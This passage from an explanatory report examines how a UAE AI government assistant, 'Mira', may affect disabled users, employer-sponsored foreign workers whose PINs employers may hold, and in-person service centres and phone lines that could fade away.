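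The effect on people with disabilities will also vary. Speech helps blind users and text helps deaf users, but a voice system may rarely recognise what someone with a speech impairment says, and a face check can fail for someone who cannot hold the phone still. U-Ask already offers text, voice and video. Abu Dhabi's TAMM has voice navigation and pods for live face-to-face support in Arabic and English, according to Dubai Eye's *Abu Dhabi unveils world's first AI public servant*. TAMM belongs to the emirate, so its pods may not help with federal services. The government's AI charter promises technology "without exclusion or discrimination", and testing Mira with disabled users before March would be a good first step towards that.

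Workers whose employers handle their papers are probably the largest group at risk. Most foreign employees hold a residence permit that their employer sponsors, and the company's government relations officer usually prepares the application, which the worker may never see. Mira could help by letting workers look up their own status, see what the employer has submitted and learn about a refusal directly. It could also change nothing for them if companies use a separate business account and only the account holder receives the messages.

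An employer might even control the worker's side of the conversation. A supervisor who sets up UAE Pass for 40 labourers and keeps their PINs could agree to a contract change in each man's name, and the record would show 40 valid confirmations. For contracts and resignations, Mira could contact the worker separately in his own language and offer him a private way to reach a labour ministry employee. That would slow down some honest companies, but a contract change is rarely too urgent to wait a day.

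### Counters and staff

Service centres remain part of the system. Federal bodies run their own, and licensed private centres in Dubai process residence applications for people who prefer to deal with a clerk. Small typing offices around the country fill in forms for a fee. The November announcements included no order to close any of them, and the practical guide assumes that UAE Government entities will provide human support when needed.

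The announcements also did not promise to keep the centres open. A centre that loses most of its visitors could cut its hours, then its staff, and gradually close without anyone having decided to close it. The people who still needed it would mostly have unusual cases, little education or no suitable phone, and they would have to travel further. In Al Bayan, Al Marri includes ways to reach an employee among his conditions for Mira's success, but he does not specify whether he means a counter, a telephone line or a chat window.

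A phone line with interpreters would help a worker who cannot read, and it could stay open during a fault in the app if it ran on separate systems. A counter helps someone whose fingerprint or face the software fails to recognise, because an employee can inspect their passport. Staff at both would need to be able to start and finish applications themselves. If they could only open Mira on their own screens, an outage would stop them too, and they could only repeat Mira's refusal to the translator in Sharjah.
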